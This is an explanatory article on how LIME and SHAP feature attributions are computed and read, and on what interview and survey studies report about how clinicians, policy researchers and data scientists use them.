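# How clinicians and policy researchers use LIME and SHAP feature attributions

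## What do LIME and SHAP show about a single prediction?

Hospitals and lenders use predictive models, which are programs that take one person's record and return a number, such as the probability that a patient will deteriorate or that an applicant will get a loan. Many of these models combine hundreds of decision trees or the layers of a neural network, and even someone who reads the code cannot follow how one record led to one number. A feature attribution partly remedies this. It is a set of numbers, one for each input (or "feature"), and each number, called the feature's contribution, is a measure of how much that feature contributed to one prediction.

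LIME and SHAP are two common ways of computing those numbers. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a rule from game theory. Both work on a finished model, and in their general form they only need to run it, without access to its internals. The contributions therefore describe how the model behaves, including its mistakes, rather than measuring the patient's illness or the applicant's reliability.

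In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 doctors and policy researchers who had used methods like LIME and SHAP in their work. The doctors studied diagnostic models, and the policy researchers studied models of financial decisions. Eleven of the 26 said they understood the technical details of LIME, but none understood the inner workings of any other method. Any who read SHAP charts therefore did so without knowing where the bars come from, which matters because LIME and SHAP charts look much alike but use different calculations.

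### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

A complicated model may behave almost like a simple one near a single case, just as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight. LIME fits that simple local model and reports its coefficients.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the standard software does this for tabular data, the usual form of credit files and many medical records. The program first divides each numerical feature into ranges, by default four, each holding a quarter of the training cases. "Respiratory rate" thus becomes a yes-or-no item such as "respiratory rate above 22". The program then takes four more steps.

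1. The program perturbs the case. For every artificial case it picks a range at random on each feature and draws a value from inside that range. The documentation of the LIME software gives 5,000 artificial cases as the default.
2. It runs the model on each artificial case and records the prediction.
3. It weights each artificial case by proximity, so that cases resembling the original count for more.
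4. It fits a sparse linear model (one with few terms) to the recorded predictions. The inputs to this linear model are the yes-or-no items: does the artificial case fall in the same range as the original, feature by feature?

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

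Here *x* is the case to explain, *f* is the original model and *g* is a candidate from the family *G* of simple models. Each *z* is an artificial case, *z′* is the same case written as yes-or-no items, and π is the proximity weight. The loss 𝓛 grows as the simple model's predictions differ more from the original model's, and differences close to *x* count the most. The term Ω penalises complexity. In the 2016 paper, it rules out any explanation with more than *K* terms. This makes the minimisation intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate it by choosing *K* features with Lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fitting the weights by least squares. The current software for tables shows up to ten features by default.

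A LIME contribution of +0.12 beside "respiratory rate above 22" means that, within the fitted linear model, an artificial patient in that range gets a prediction 0.12 higher than an otherwise matching one outside it. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that a patient's values affect the explanation only through the ranges they fall into. Two patients who share all their ranges therefore get the same LIME explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different risks.

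LIME's default neighbourhood is wide. Garreau and von Luxburg give the weight of an artificial case that differs from the original on *k* features as exp(−*k*/2ν²), where ν is a width that the user can set. The software's default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. At that width, an artificial patient who differs from the real one on every feature still gets 41% of the weight of a perfect match, however many features there are. If each feature is divided into four equally likely ranges, the average artificial case differs on three quarters of the features and gets about half the weight of a perfect match.

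LIME passes some basic tests. Garreau and von Luxburg show that when the original model is linear, LIME's contributions are proportional to the model's coefficients, and features the model never uses get a contribution of zero, apart from sampling noise. They also found that LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the data into boxes, as decision trees do. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model bends sharply even close to the case, there may be no linear explanation that is faithful to it. The software returns a measure of fit (R², the share of the variation in predictions that the linear model reproduces), so a reader who has that figure can see when the fit was poor.

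### SHAP: a gap divided among the features

SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction for one person and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the features. The average, called the base value, is calculated over a set of reference cases called the background data, and the choice of these cases affects every feature's contribution.

To do so, SHAP has to estimate what the model would predict with only some features known. Most models cannot run with blanks in the record, so the software fills the unknown features with values from the background data and averages the resulting predictions. The rule for dividing the gap comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to share a team's winnings among players (in SHAP, the features) when they are worth more in some combinations than in others.

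Suppose a model uses two features, A and B. It predicts 0.10 with neither feature known, 0.20 with A alone, 0.30 with B alone and 0.60 with both. The gap to divide between the features is 0.50. If A is added first, it raises the prediction from 0.10 to 0.20, and B then raises it from 0.20 to 0.60. If B is added first, it raises the prediction from 0.10 to 0.30, and A then raises it from 0.30 to 0.60.

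| Order | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B, then A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Average (the SHAP contribution) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A's contribution is 0.20 and B's is 0.30, but A never moves the prediction by 0.20. It moves the prediction by 0.10 on its own and by 0.30 once B is known. Separately, the two features account for only 0.30 of the gap (0.10 from A and 0.20 from B). The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are known, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between them.

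With more features the principle is the same and the bookkeeping is longer:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features that excludes feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The term in square brackets is what *i* adds to the prediction when it joins *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, the fraction is always one half, which gives the plain averages in the table.

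Interpretable Machine Learning, a course at LMU Munich, works through an example with three features: humidity, temperature and wind speed. The average prediction is 4,515, and the prediction for the day in question is 2,573. Humidity raises the prediction by 120 when no other feature is known and by 91 when only wind speed is known. It lowers the prediction by 27 when only temperature is known and by 50 when both other features are known. Humidity comes first in two of the six possible orderings and last in two, so the +120 and the −50 count double in the average, which is +34. This small positive value therefore combines positive and negative effects. Temperature gets −1,654 and wind speed −322.

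The three contributions in that example sum to −1,942, exactly the distance from 4,515 to 2,573. This holds for every SHAP explanation computed exactly:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i$$

where φ₀ is the base value. Lundberg and Lee call the property local accuracy. It follows from the way the calculation works, since each ordering is a walk from the base value to the prediction, and an average of such walks has the same two ends. They combine it with two further requirements. A missing feature must get no contribution, and if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every possible group, that feature's contribution must not fall. Only the Shapley values, they show, satisfy all three. The theorem accounts for a good part of SHAP's reputation, but it applies only once someone has fixed what "unknown" means. A different way of filling the blanks gives different contributions,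 and these satisfy the theorem just as well.

In a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between this person's value and the average value. An applicant with an average salary therefore gets a salary contribution of zero, however large the salary coefficient is.

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because ten features form 1,024 groups and thirty form more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose shortcut, Kernel SHAP, turns out to be LIME's regression with other settings. It drops the complexity penalty and replaces the proximity weight with

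$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where *M* is the number of features and |*z′*| is how many of them are known. With ten features, a group of one gets a weight of 0.1 and a group of five gets about 0.0014, so the regression attends mostly to nearly empty and nearly full groups. For the completely empty and completely full groups the weight is infinite, which forces the explanation to start at the base value and end at the prediction.

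LIME's usual weights do not force its contributions to add up to the original model's prediction, which explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Lundberg and Lee class LIME among the "additive" methods, while Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers, warn that LIME explanations are not additive. Both are partly right, because LIME's intercept and contributions add up to the prediction of the fitted linear model, which the software reports separately, but that prediction need not match the original model's. Readers can check that a SHAP chart is complete by adding the bars, but they cannot do this with LIME.

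### Reading a chart

The two charts below are invented, but they follow SHAP's rule. The last column in each shows the running total. The loan model predicts the probability of approval. The debt-to-income ratio compares an applicant's debt payments with income.

*Invented chart: a loan application*

| Feature | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | | 0.60 |
| Credit score | −0.20 | 0.40 |
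| Debt-to-income ratio | −0.12 | 0.28 |
| Salary | +0.09 | 0.37 |
| Employment length | −0.04 | 0.33 |
| All other features | +0.02 | 0.35 |
| Prediction | | 0.35 |

The hospital model predicts the probability that a patient will deteriorate. Lactate, a substance in the blood, tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen.

*Invented chart: a patient on a ward*

| Feature | Contribution | Running total |
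|---|---|---|
| Base value | | 0.08 |
| Respiratory rate | +0.12 | 0.20 |
| Lactate | +0.07 | 0.27 |
| Age | +0.05 | 0.32 |
| Oxygen saturation | +0.03 | 0.35 |
| Blood pressure | −0.02 | 0.33 |
| All other features | −0.02 | 0.31 |
| Prediction | | 0.31 |

Readers usually look first at the top-k features, which are the *k* features with the largest contributions in absolute size, whether they raise or lower the prediction. For the loan, the top three are credit score, debt-to-income ratio and salary, even though salary moves the prediction in the opposite direction from the other two. For the patient, they are respiratory rate, lactate and age.

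The sign of a contribution shows whether the feature raised (positive) or lowered (negative) the model's prediction. Salary raised this applicant's probability of approval, and blood pressure slightly lowered this patient's probability of deterioration. Readers need to know what the model predicts to interpret the sign, because a positive contribution is good news for the applicant but bad news for the patient.

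A reader can also compare features with each other by rank, sign or size (cross-feature comparison). For example, credit score subtracted more than twice as much as salary added, and respiratory rate contributed as much as lactate and age together. Lakkaraju and colleagues' interviewees described all three habits, though not everyone had all three.

Some details of SHAP's *waterfall plot*, the standard chart for a single prediction, are easy to misread. According to the software's guide, the reader starts with the base value at the bottom and works upwards through red bars that raise the prediction and blue bars that lower it. Features appear in order of the size of their contributions, and if there are too many for ten rows, the program merges the smallest into one. The merged row shows a net figure, so the "+0.02" in the loan chart could be one small contribution or several that nearly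 cancel. None of them can be larger than the 0.04 for employment length, because a larger contribution would have its own row.

Only the first and last figures in the column are predictions. The running totals between them depend on the order in which the program stacks the bars, and they are the detail most likely to mislead a careful reader. For example, the 0.40 in the loan chart is not what the model would predict from the credit score alone. In the hand calculation, a chart that listed A first would climb from 0.10 to 0.30, but the prediction with only A known was 0.20.

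How to read a SHAP value also depends on its units. The invented charts use probabilities, but for classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, the SHAP software by default reports log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, bars of equal length can represent different changes in probability. A contribution of +1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises a probability of 0.05 only to about 0.13. Percentages can also mislead. Padmanabhan and colleagues report a heart patient whose SHAP contributions sum to −0.1915, and describe this as a predicted risk about 36% below average. Those figures imply a base value of roughly 0.53 and a prediction of roughly 0.34, so the 36% is a relative drop, equivalent to 19 percentage points.

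The same patient's prediction offers a rare comparison of the two methods. The model is a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) built on 1,189 heart records and left untuned because it was meant as a demonstration. SHAP's largest negative contribution was −0.15, for chest pain type, and it gave +0.14 to ST slope, a feature of the heart tracing. LIME gave ST slope +0.19, the absence of chest pain on exertion −0.13, and chest pain type only −0.02. The methods agree on the direction of the two features they share here, but differ more than sevenfold on the size of chest pain type's contribution. They can differ this much without either being wrong, because SHAP averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could become known, while LIME gives the effect, in a fitted linear model, of a feature's value falling inside a range.

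### Reviewing a model and deciding a case

People use these charts to decide individual cases and to review models, which means examining predictions to judge whether a model is sound. These uses correspond to the distinction Ribeiro and colleagues make between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to put it into use.

In the invented loan example, a loan officer has an applicant waiting and must approve, refuse or ask for more documents. The chart may help the officer talk to the applicant, but it includes no cut-off, so the officer cannot tell from it whether 0.35 means a refusal. A policy researcher, as the term is used here, does not decide applications. They might ask whether a model should lower anyone's chances by 0.20 because of a credit score, and whether it does so more often for some groups than for others. The twelve policy researchers whom Lakkaraju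 and colleagues interviewed used attributions to understand financial decision models. They were therefore reviewing models, which is a different task from the one that evidence about loan officers covers.

In medicine one person may do both. The fourteen doctors in the same interviews were also researchers, and they used attributions to understand models that diagnose disease. A doctor on a ward can compare the attributions with what she knows of the patient. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the chart lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. The doctor may also know things that are not in the record. If a nurse measured the respiratory rate in the second invented chart just after the patient had climbed the stairs, the doctor has good reason to doubt the largest bar. She cannot correct the prediction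 by subtracting 0.12, because a contribution is an average over many combinations of known features. She would have to enter a resting rate and run the model again.

In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) found two purposes for explanations in the medical literature. Clinicians in earlier interviews wanted to see which features a model used so they could check whether those were appropriate, and also needed to justify decisions to colleagues and patients. Markus and colleagues add that explanations cannot guarantee that a model has the properties a reviewer hopes for.

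The best argument for using attributions to review a model is that they can reveal flaws that accuracy figures hide. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that one prediction rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned an accident of formatting. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a similar flaw in a pneumonia model, which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because those patients had received the quickest treatment. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that attributions for a few cases would have exposed the pattern, though a doctor deciding about one patient without asthma would have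 had no occasion to notice it.

A reviewer therefore needs many charts, and it matters which ones. Ribeiro and colleagues offer a companion procedure, SP-LIME, which picks a small set of representative cases whose explanations don't repeat one another. A single chart can be reason enough to send the model back if a patient's ID number is among the top features, as could happen with a data leak they describe. But even twenty well-chosen charts full of sensible features only support the twenty predictions they explain, not the model as a whole.

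## What do clinicians and policy researchers say they look at?

The most direct evidence on how doctors and policy researchers read feature attributions comes from interviews that Lakkaraju and colleagues published in 2022. They interviewed 26 people who regularly used explanation methods at work, for 30 minutes each, with a list of questions they were free to depart from. Fourteen were doctors who also did research, and they worked on models for diseases ranging from diabetes to rare cancers. The other twelve were policy researchers who worked on models such as those that approve loans. Sixteen of the 26 had used explanation tools for more than a year, and the rest for roughly six months to a year. Besides methods like LIME and SHAP, twelve had used gradient-based methods, which use a neural network's internals to measure how sensitive its output is to each input.

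The paper's abstract calls these people "decision-makers" and "policymakers". These terms are less precise than the paper's description of its sample, so readers may mistakenly cite the interviews as evidence about loan officers or legislators.

### Three reading habits

When asked how they used explanations, all 26 interviewees said they look at the feature attributions for each prediction of interest and concentrate on the top 5 to 8 features. LIME's software and SHAP's waterfall plot both show up to ten rows by default, so these readers pass over some of them. They also choose which predictions to examine, and someone who examines only surprising cases will form a different view of the model from someone who examines cases at random.

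Twenty-one of the 26 also look at the sign, but only for certain features. The paper gives the example of someone checking whether salary contributes positively to a loan approval. That person already has an expectation about salary and is using the chart to test it. Nineteen compare features with each other by sign, rank and value, so at least 14 people both check the sign of certain features and compare features with each other.

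| Kind of answer | What interviewees reported | Number (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Look at the top 5 to 8 features | 26 |
| Habit | Look at the sign for certain features | 21 |
| Habit | Compare features by sign, rank and value | 19 |
| Like | Getting some understanding of deep learning models | 26 |
| Like | Seeing which features push up and which push down | 21 |
| Like | Seeing the most important features | 19 |
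| Like | Comparing the relative importance of features | 18 |
| Complaint | No conversation with the explanation | 25 |
| Complaint | No interactive follow-up | 24 |
| Complaint | No way to tell how accurate an explanation is | 24 |
| Complaint | No custom questions | 23 |
| Complaint | Too little on subgroups | 21 |
| Wish | Full conversations with the model | 25 |
| Wish | Reliable accuracy measures for explanations | 24 |
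| Wish | Better explanations for subgroups | 24 |
| Wish | Custom questions | 22 |

All 26 read the top features, but only 19 said they liked seeing them. Some may read the top features simply because that is what the software offers.

### Reading without knowing the method

Only eleven of the 26 said they understood LIME, and none said they understood SHAP. At least ten people check signs, and at least eight compare features, even though they don't know how either method calculates the attributions.

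Even the eleven are poorly prepared to read a SHAP chart. Someone who knows LIME will probably read a bar of +0.12 beside "respiratory rate" as a comparison of patients inside and outside some range, and overlook that SHAP measures it from a base value, which depends on the background data. If a hospital replaces background data from all its wards with data from intensive care, where most patients breathe fast, the bar may shrink or even change sign, although the patient and the model are the same. A reader who has never heard of a base value has no reason to ask which patients were used to calculate it.

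A doctor can act on a lactate result without knowing the chemistry of the test, but the result comes with a reference range, and somebody has measured the test's typical error. An attribution usually comes with neither a reference range nor a measured error. Twenty-four of the interviewees complained that they could not tell how accurate an explanation was. One said they worried constantly about using an incorrect explanation, and equally about ignoring a correct one. Lakkaraju and colleagues mention a Bayesian version of LIME that attaches confidence values to its explanations, and they think other methods need something similar.

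The most common complaint was that interviewees couldn't follow up on an explanation. One found it "extremely frustrating to just look at one explanation" per prediction. The 21 who wanted more on subgroups had a related problem. A policy researcher who suspects that a loan model marks down one group more often than another can't check this with a single applicant's chart, and would have to combine many charts by hand.

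Many interviewees pictured the remedy as a conversation with a colleague, in which they could ask why the model had made a diagnosis or a risk assessment. When asked what such a system should do, 24 said it should not require them to learn and write commands, and 24 said it should describe how accurate its explanations are. Twenty-three wanted it to keep track of context and take follow-up questions, and 21 wanted answers in real time. Only 17 wanted it to decide which explanation method to run.

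The comparison with a colleague is limited because a colleague can report what she had in mind when she made a diagnosis. LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs and calculate feature attributions from the results, even when clinicians use them through a chat interface.

### How much weight the interviews can bear

Everything in the table is self-reported. Nobody observed the 26 participants at work or checked whether the eleven who said they understood LIME could explain it. The sample also included only people who already used explanation methods, which excluded doctors who had tried SHAP and given up. The unanimous finding that participants look at the top features is therefore less informative than it seems, because someone who doesn't look at them has little use for feature attributions.

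The paper also argues for dialogue systems, and three of its five authors went on to build one. This interest did not necessarily influence the answers, and 24 of the 26 interviewees brought up dialogue without being asked about it directly.

This probably also explains why the paper gives the number of people who wanted a dialogue as 24 in one place and 25 in another. Both figures are right if 24 raised the idea themselves and one of the other two said yes when the interviewers asked. The other mismatches are harder to explain. Twenty-three people disliked being unable to ask custom questions, but only 22 called custom questions important. For subgroup explanations, the figures are 21 and 24. Differences of two or three people are too small to interpret.

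More seriously, Lakkaraju and colleagues report no results by profession. Only two people did not complain about accuracy, so the complaint was common in both groups, made by at least twelve of the fourteen doctors and at least ten of the twelve policy researchers. The split is much less clear for reading habits. Seven people did not compare features, so the number who did could be anywhere from seven to fourteen among the doctors and from five to twelve among the policy researchers. The eleven people who understood LIME could all have been doctors, or all policy researchers. The interviews therefore can't show whether doctors and policy researchers read attributions differently.

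Observing people as they use the tools would help with the problem of self-report, but in the studies closest to this subject, the people observed were data scientists. For *Understanding Data Scientists’ use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, a master's thesis written at ING Bank, Baghele (2021) first interviewed four data scientists. One asked how stable the top five features in SHAP or LIME are over time, which sounds much like the habit that all 26 interviewees described. Baghele then gave ten data scientists a model of home-equity credit with faults planted in the data. Five saw SHAP charts, and five saw the output of a generalised additive model, which people can read directly because it learns a separate curve for each feature.

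Nine of the ten participants noticed the crudest fault, a visible spike in the chart that appeared because Baghele had overwritten one feature with its average value for a tenth of the good-risk applicants. Only two noticed that two features held the same information under different names, and only one noticed that a single category appeared under three labels. Five saw something odd and did not pursue it, perhaps partly because they had only about an hour. Participants were nonetheless skeptical of the model, rating their likelihood of deploying it at an average of 2.85 on a seven-point scale. The result is a reason for caution about the 19 people who say they compare features, because most of Baghele's participants did not notice the duplicate features even though they had both in front of them and answered questions about each.

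Baghele modelled the thesis on *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), for which Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197. According to Baghele, they found that people relied too much on explanations and also failed to use them where they would have helped.

The way people read feature attributions may also change with experience. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) asked 23 data scientists to think aloud while exploring a dataset of *Titanic* passengers with SHAP charts available. The eleven novices went through the charts thoroughly and let them guide the exploration. The twelve experts started from their own hypotheses and consulted the charts when they needed them. On a ten-question quiz afterwards, the novices averaged 80.9% and the experts 74.2%, but scores within each group varied by about 17 points, so the difference could easily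 be due to chance. Confidence was about 6 out of 7 in both groups.

Naqvi and colleagues also had trouble with self-assessment. In an early recruitment round, which they later discarded, almost everyone rated their knowledge of AI highly, and the researchers dropped the rating scale because it could not separate experts from novices. The figure of eleven people who understand LIME is also based on self-assessment.

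### TalkToModel: an answer to the complaint about follow-up

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents the dialogue system that grew out of the interviews. TalkToModel is built for models that work on tables of data. A user can ask how important body mass index is for patients over thirty, then which features matter more "for these people", and then what would happen if their glucose fell by ten.

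A question goes through three stages.

1. A language model translates it into a small query language, similar to the ones people use to search databases. The language has operations for selecting a group, changing a value, listing the top-k features and finding a counterfactual explanation (a change to the inputs that would have changed the prediction). Other operations look up the previous selection, so that "these people" refers to the right patients.
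2. The system runs the query on the model and the data. If the query calls for an attribution, it computes several and keeps one.
3. It puts the results into a prewritten template. The language model never writes the answer itself, so it can't make up a finding.

For the second stage, Slack and colleagues needed a way to choose between attributions automatically. The system computes LIME with four different neighbourhood widths and Kernel SHAP once, then scores each result by disturbing the features it ranks highest and seeing how far the prediction moves:

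$$\mathrm{Fudge}(f,x,m)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f(x)-f(x+\epsilon_n\odot m)\bigr|$$

$$\mathrm{Faith}(\phi,f,x,K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Fudge}\bigl(f,x,\mathbb{1}(k,\phi)\bigr)$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* the case and φ the attribution under test. The list *m* has a one for each feature to disturb and a zero for the rest, and ε is a small random disturbance, drawn 10,000 times. The expression 𝟙(*k*, φ) marks the top *k* features according to φ. The sum runs from the top feature alone to the top half of the features, which is four for the diabetes data. If disturbing glucose moves a prediction by 0.06 on average and disturbing age moves it by 0.01, an attribution that ranks glucose first has a larger first term than one that ranks age first. The system picks the attribution with the highest total or, if two totals are very close, the one that is more stable under small changes to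 the case.

This provides part of the accuracy check that 24 interviewees wanted. The score depends only on which features come first by absolute size, so two attributions with the same ranking get the same score even if one has glucose raising the risk and the other has it lowering it. A high score supports the habit that all 26 interviewees share, but not reading the sign or judging how much bigger one contribution is than another. The system also uses the score internally. In the sample conversation that Slack and colleagues print, the user learns where body mass index ranks, but not how well the chosen attribution scored or whether the others disagreed with it.

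Slack and colleagues tested the translation stage on questions that online workers had reworded. The best language model produced exactly the right query for 76.8% of questions about the diabetes data and 63.5% of those about a German credit dataset. For questions that combined operations in ways not covered in training, the figures were 51.2% and 44.6%. The models dated from 2022, and a current one would probably do better, but a mistranslated question can still produce a correct and fluent answer to something the user didn't ask.

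They then compared the whole system with a popular point-and-click dashboard. They recruited 45 healthcare workers online, including doctors, pharmacists, dentists and medical scribes. Of these, 43 had at most read articles about machine learning. Thirteen machine-learning professionals took the same test. After a tutorial, everyone answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, five with each tool, in random order. One question was whether glucose was more important than age for a particular patient's prediction.

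| Result | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: answers correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Professionals: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Professionals: answers correct | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 158.8 seconds | 76.3 seconds |

The healthcare workers answered about 79% of questions correctly with TalkToModel and about 49% with the dashboard, counting unanswered questions as wrong. Of the 45 workers, 82% found TalkToModel easier and 73% said they would be more likely to use it in future. Only 54% of the professionals preferred it for future use, and one wrote that he or she would almost always rather look at the data than get an answer within seconds.

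Two questions about the most important features for an individual prediction accounted for 47% of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard. These questions required only the most basic reading of feature attributions, but the workers got them wrong because they had to open the right tab, select the right patient and sort the features, steps that TalkToModel removed.

The test shows that people find an attribution faster and more reliably when they can ask for it in words. It did not measure whether they understood the attribution or would treat patients better. The healthcare workers also differed from the people whose complaints inspired the system, since nearly all were new to machine learning. No policy researchers took part. Slack and colleagues call for trials in doctors' offices and laboratories.

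Later designs rely more on the language model. *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* presents example conversations in which a clinician asks which variables a cardiovascular risk score uses, which patients its developers trained it on, and why it gave a certain prediction. Free text is more flexible than a template, but it brings back the risk of invented answers that Slack and colleagues had eliminated. A hospital that wants written explanations without a dialogue could print one beside each SHAP chart.

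### What other practitioners report

No later survey has repeated the 2022 questions with doctors and policy researchers. The most similar surveys cover people who build or study models. For instance, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about conflicting explanations while the 2022 study was under way.

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 experts in language technology between December 2023 and September 2024. The features in these experts' work are mostly words. Eight used SHAP-based methods, seven used LIME and six used gradient-based methods. Eleven said their methods were not sufficient for their goals, and four said they were. The experts had trouble judging the quality of an explanation because they lacked agreed measures and rarely had a correct explanation to compare it with. Some also lacked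 knowledge of the field the model served. For example, an engineer looking at a model for medical texts may not be able to tell whether a highlighted word is a sensible reason for the prediction. The doctors in the 2022 interviews, by contrast, had the medical knowledge but didn't know the explanation method.

Finance firms report heavy use of the same tools. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were already using AI. Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, a law firm's summary, reports that 81% of those firms used an explainability method and that the two most popular were general rankings of features and Shapley-based methods. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that the survey covered 118 firms and that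 nearly half of the AI users had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they were deploying. Because the survey collected answers from firms, it doesn't show who inside a firm looks at a SHAP chart or what that person does with it.

The newest survey is in *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026), which asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved explanations. About 71% had used feature attribution, and between them they named 16 techniques. They had chosen their methods mostly because these were easy to implement or well documented (53%) or popular (47%), and only 29% cited rigorous research behind the method. Yet 44% said explanations had helped significantly, and another 32% said moderately.

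This result is far more positive than the four satisfied experts out of fifteen, but the questions differ. A method can help with a project without doing everything its user wanted. Moshkovitz and colleagues also warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

In 2022, 24 of 26 interviewees (92%) complained that they couldn't tell how accurate explanations were. In the 2026 survey, 44% of respondents did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The lower figure is poor evidence of progress, because the 2022 study interviewed doctors and policy researchers, while the 2026 survey gave a mostly technical group a list of challenges to tick.

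Almost a quarter of the 34 had either not tested whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed that they were. The most common check, at 44%, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. Doctors are well placed to do that, but the comparison confuses whether the explanation describes the model correctly with whether the model is medically sensible. In the pneumonia case, an attribution showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death would have failed this check, even though it described the model correctly.

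## What can a reader conclude from the ranking of features?

The people Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed concentrate on the top 5 to 8 features, and most of them compare features with each other. A standard chart gives little help in judging whether either practice is justified. Reading only the top features is justified if the rest add up to little. Judging one feature more important than another is justified if the order would stay the same in a rerun and doesn't depend on how the model's developers divided information into columns.

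### The features below the cut-off

Suppose a hospital model uses 30 features and its average prediction is 0.30. For one patient, SHAP gives these contributions:

| Features | Contributions | Net effect | Total absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | +0.10, +0.07, +0.06, −0.04, +0.03 | +0.22 | 0.30 |
| Twenty others | −0.014 each | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| Five others | +0.004 each | +0.02 | 0.02 |
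| All thirty | | −0.04 | 0.60 |

The share of the total absolute contribution that the top *k* features carry is

$$\text{share}_k=\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i}|\phi_i|}$$

where φ is a feature's contribution. Here the top five carry 0.30 out of 0.60, or half. A reader who adds up only those five would expect a prediction of 0.52, but the model predicts 0.26, which is below average. None of the other 25 contributions is even half the size of the fifth. Yet eight of the small negative ones are enough to outweigh the largest positive one, and there are twenty.

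SHAP's waterfall plot can alert readers to a large combined contribution from features it doesn't list individually. With its default ten rows, it would show nine features and merge the other 21 into a single bar of −0.204, the longest on the chart. That bar comes after the named features, so a reader who stops at the eighth feature will miss it. LIME's chart has no such bar because its linear model contains only the selected features. The closest substitute is the gap between the linear model's prediction and the original model's.

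How much a shortened ranking leaves out depends on the model. In a credit model with ten inputs, three may dominate, but some hospital models have hundreds of inputs. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) explains a sepsis model that takes 25 measurements at each of 24 hourly steps, for a total of 600 inputs. A top-five list covers fewer than 1% of them.

Even a large share of the total doesn't guarantee that the top features would produce the prediction by themselves. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) tests how far SHAP's top one to nine features suffice for the model's output, using German credit records and spam messages. For every number of features, the paper's own ranking method picked more informative ones than SHAP did. The comparison favours the paper's method, which is designed to rank features by sufficiency, whereas SHAP divides the difference between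 the prediction and the average prediction among the features. But many people who read a top-five list probably assume that those five features are enough to explain the result, which SHAP doesn't calculate.

### When two features carry the same information

Suppose a loan model's inputs include salary and tax paid, which carry almost the same information about income. Knowing an applicant's income raises the predicted probability of approval by 0.12, and knowing the credit score raises it by 0.08. Whichever of salary and tax comes first in the ordering adds 0.12, and the other adds nothing because it provides no new information. Each therefore gets an average of 0.06, and credit score ranks first at 0.08. If the analyst combines salary and tax into one feature, that feature gets 0.12 and ranks above credit score, even though the applicant and the model are the same.

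*Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) describes this as dilution, where a less important feature can outrank a more important one just because nothing else in the data resembles it. The effect grows with the number of overlapping columns. If the lender added a third income column, each would get 0.04, and a reader could easily dismiss all three.

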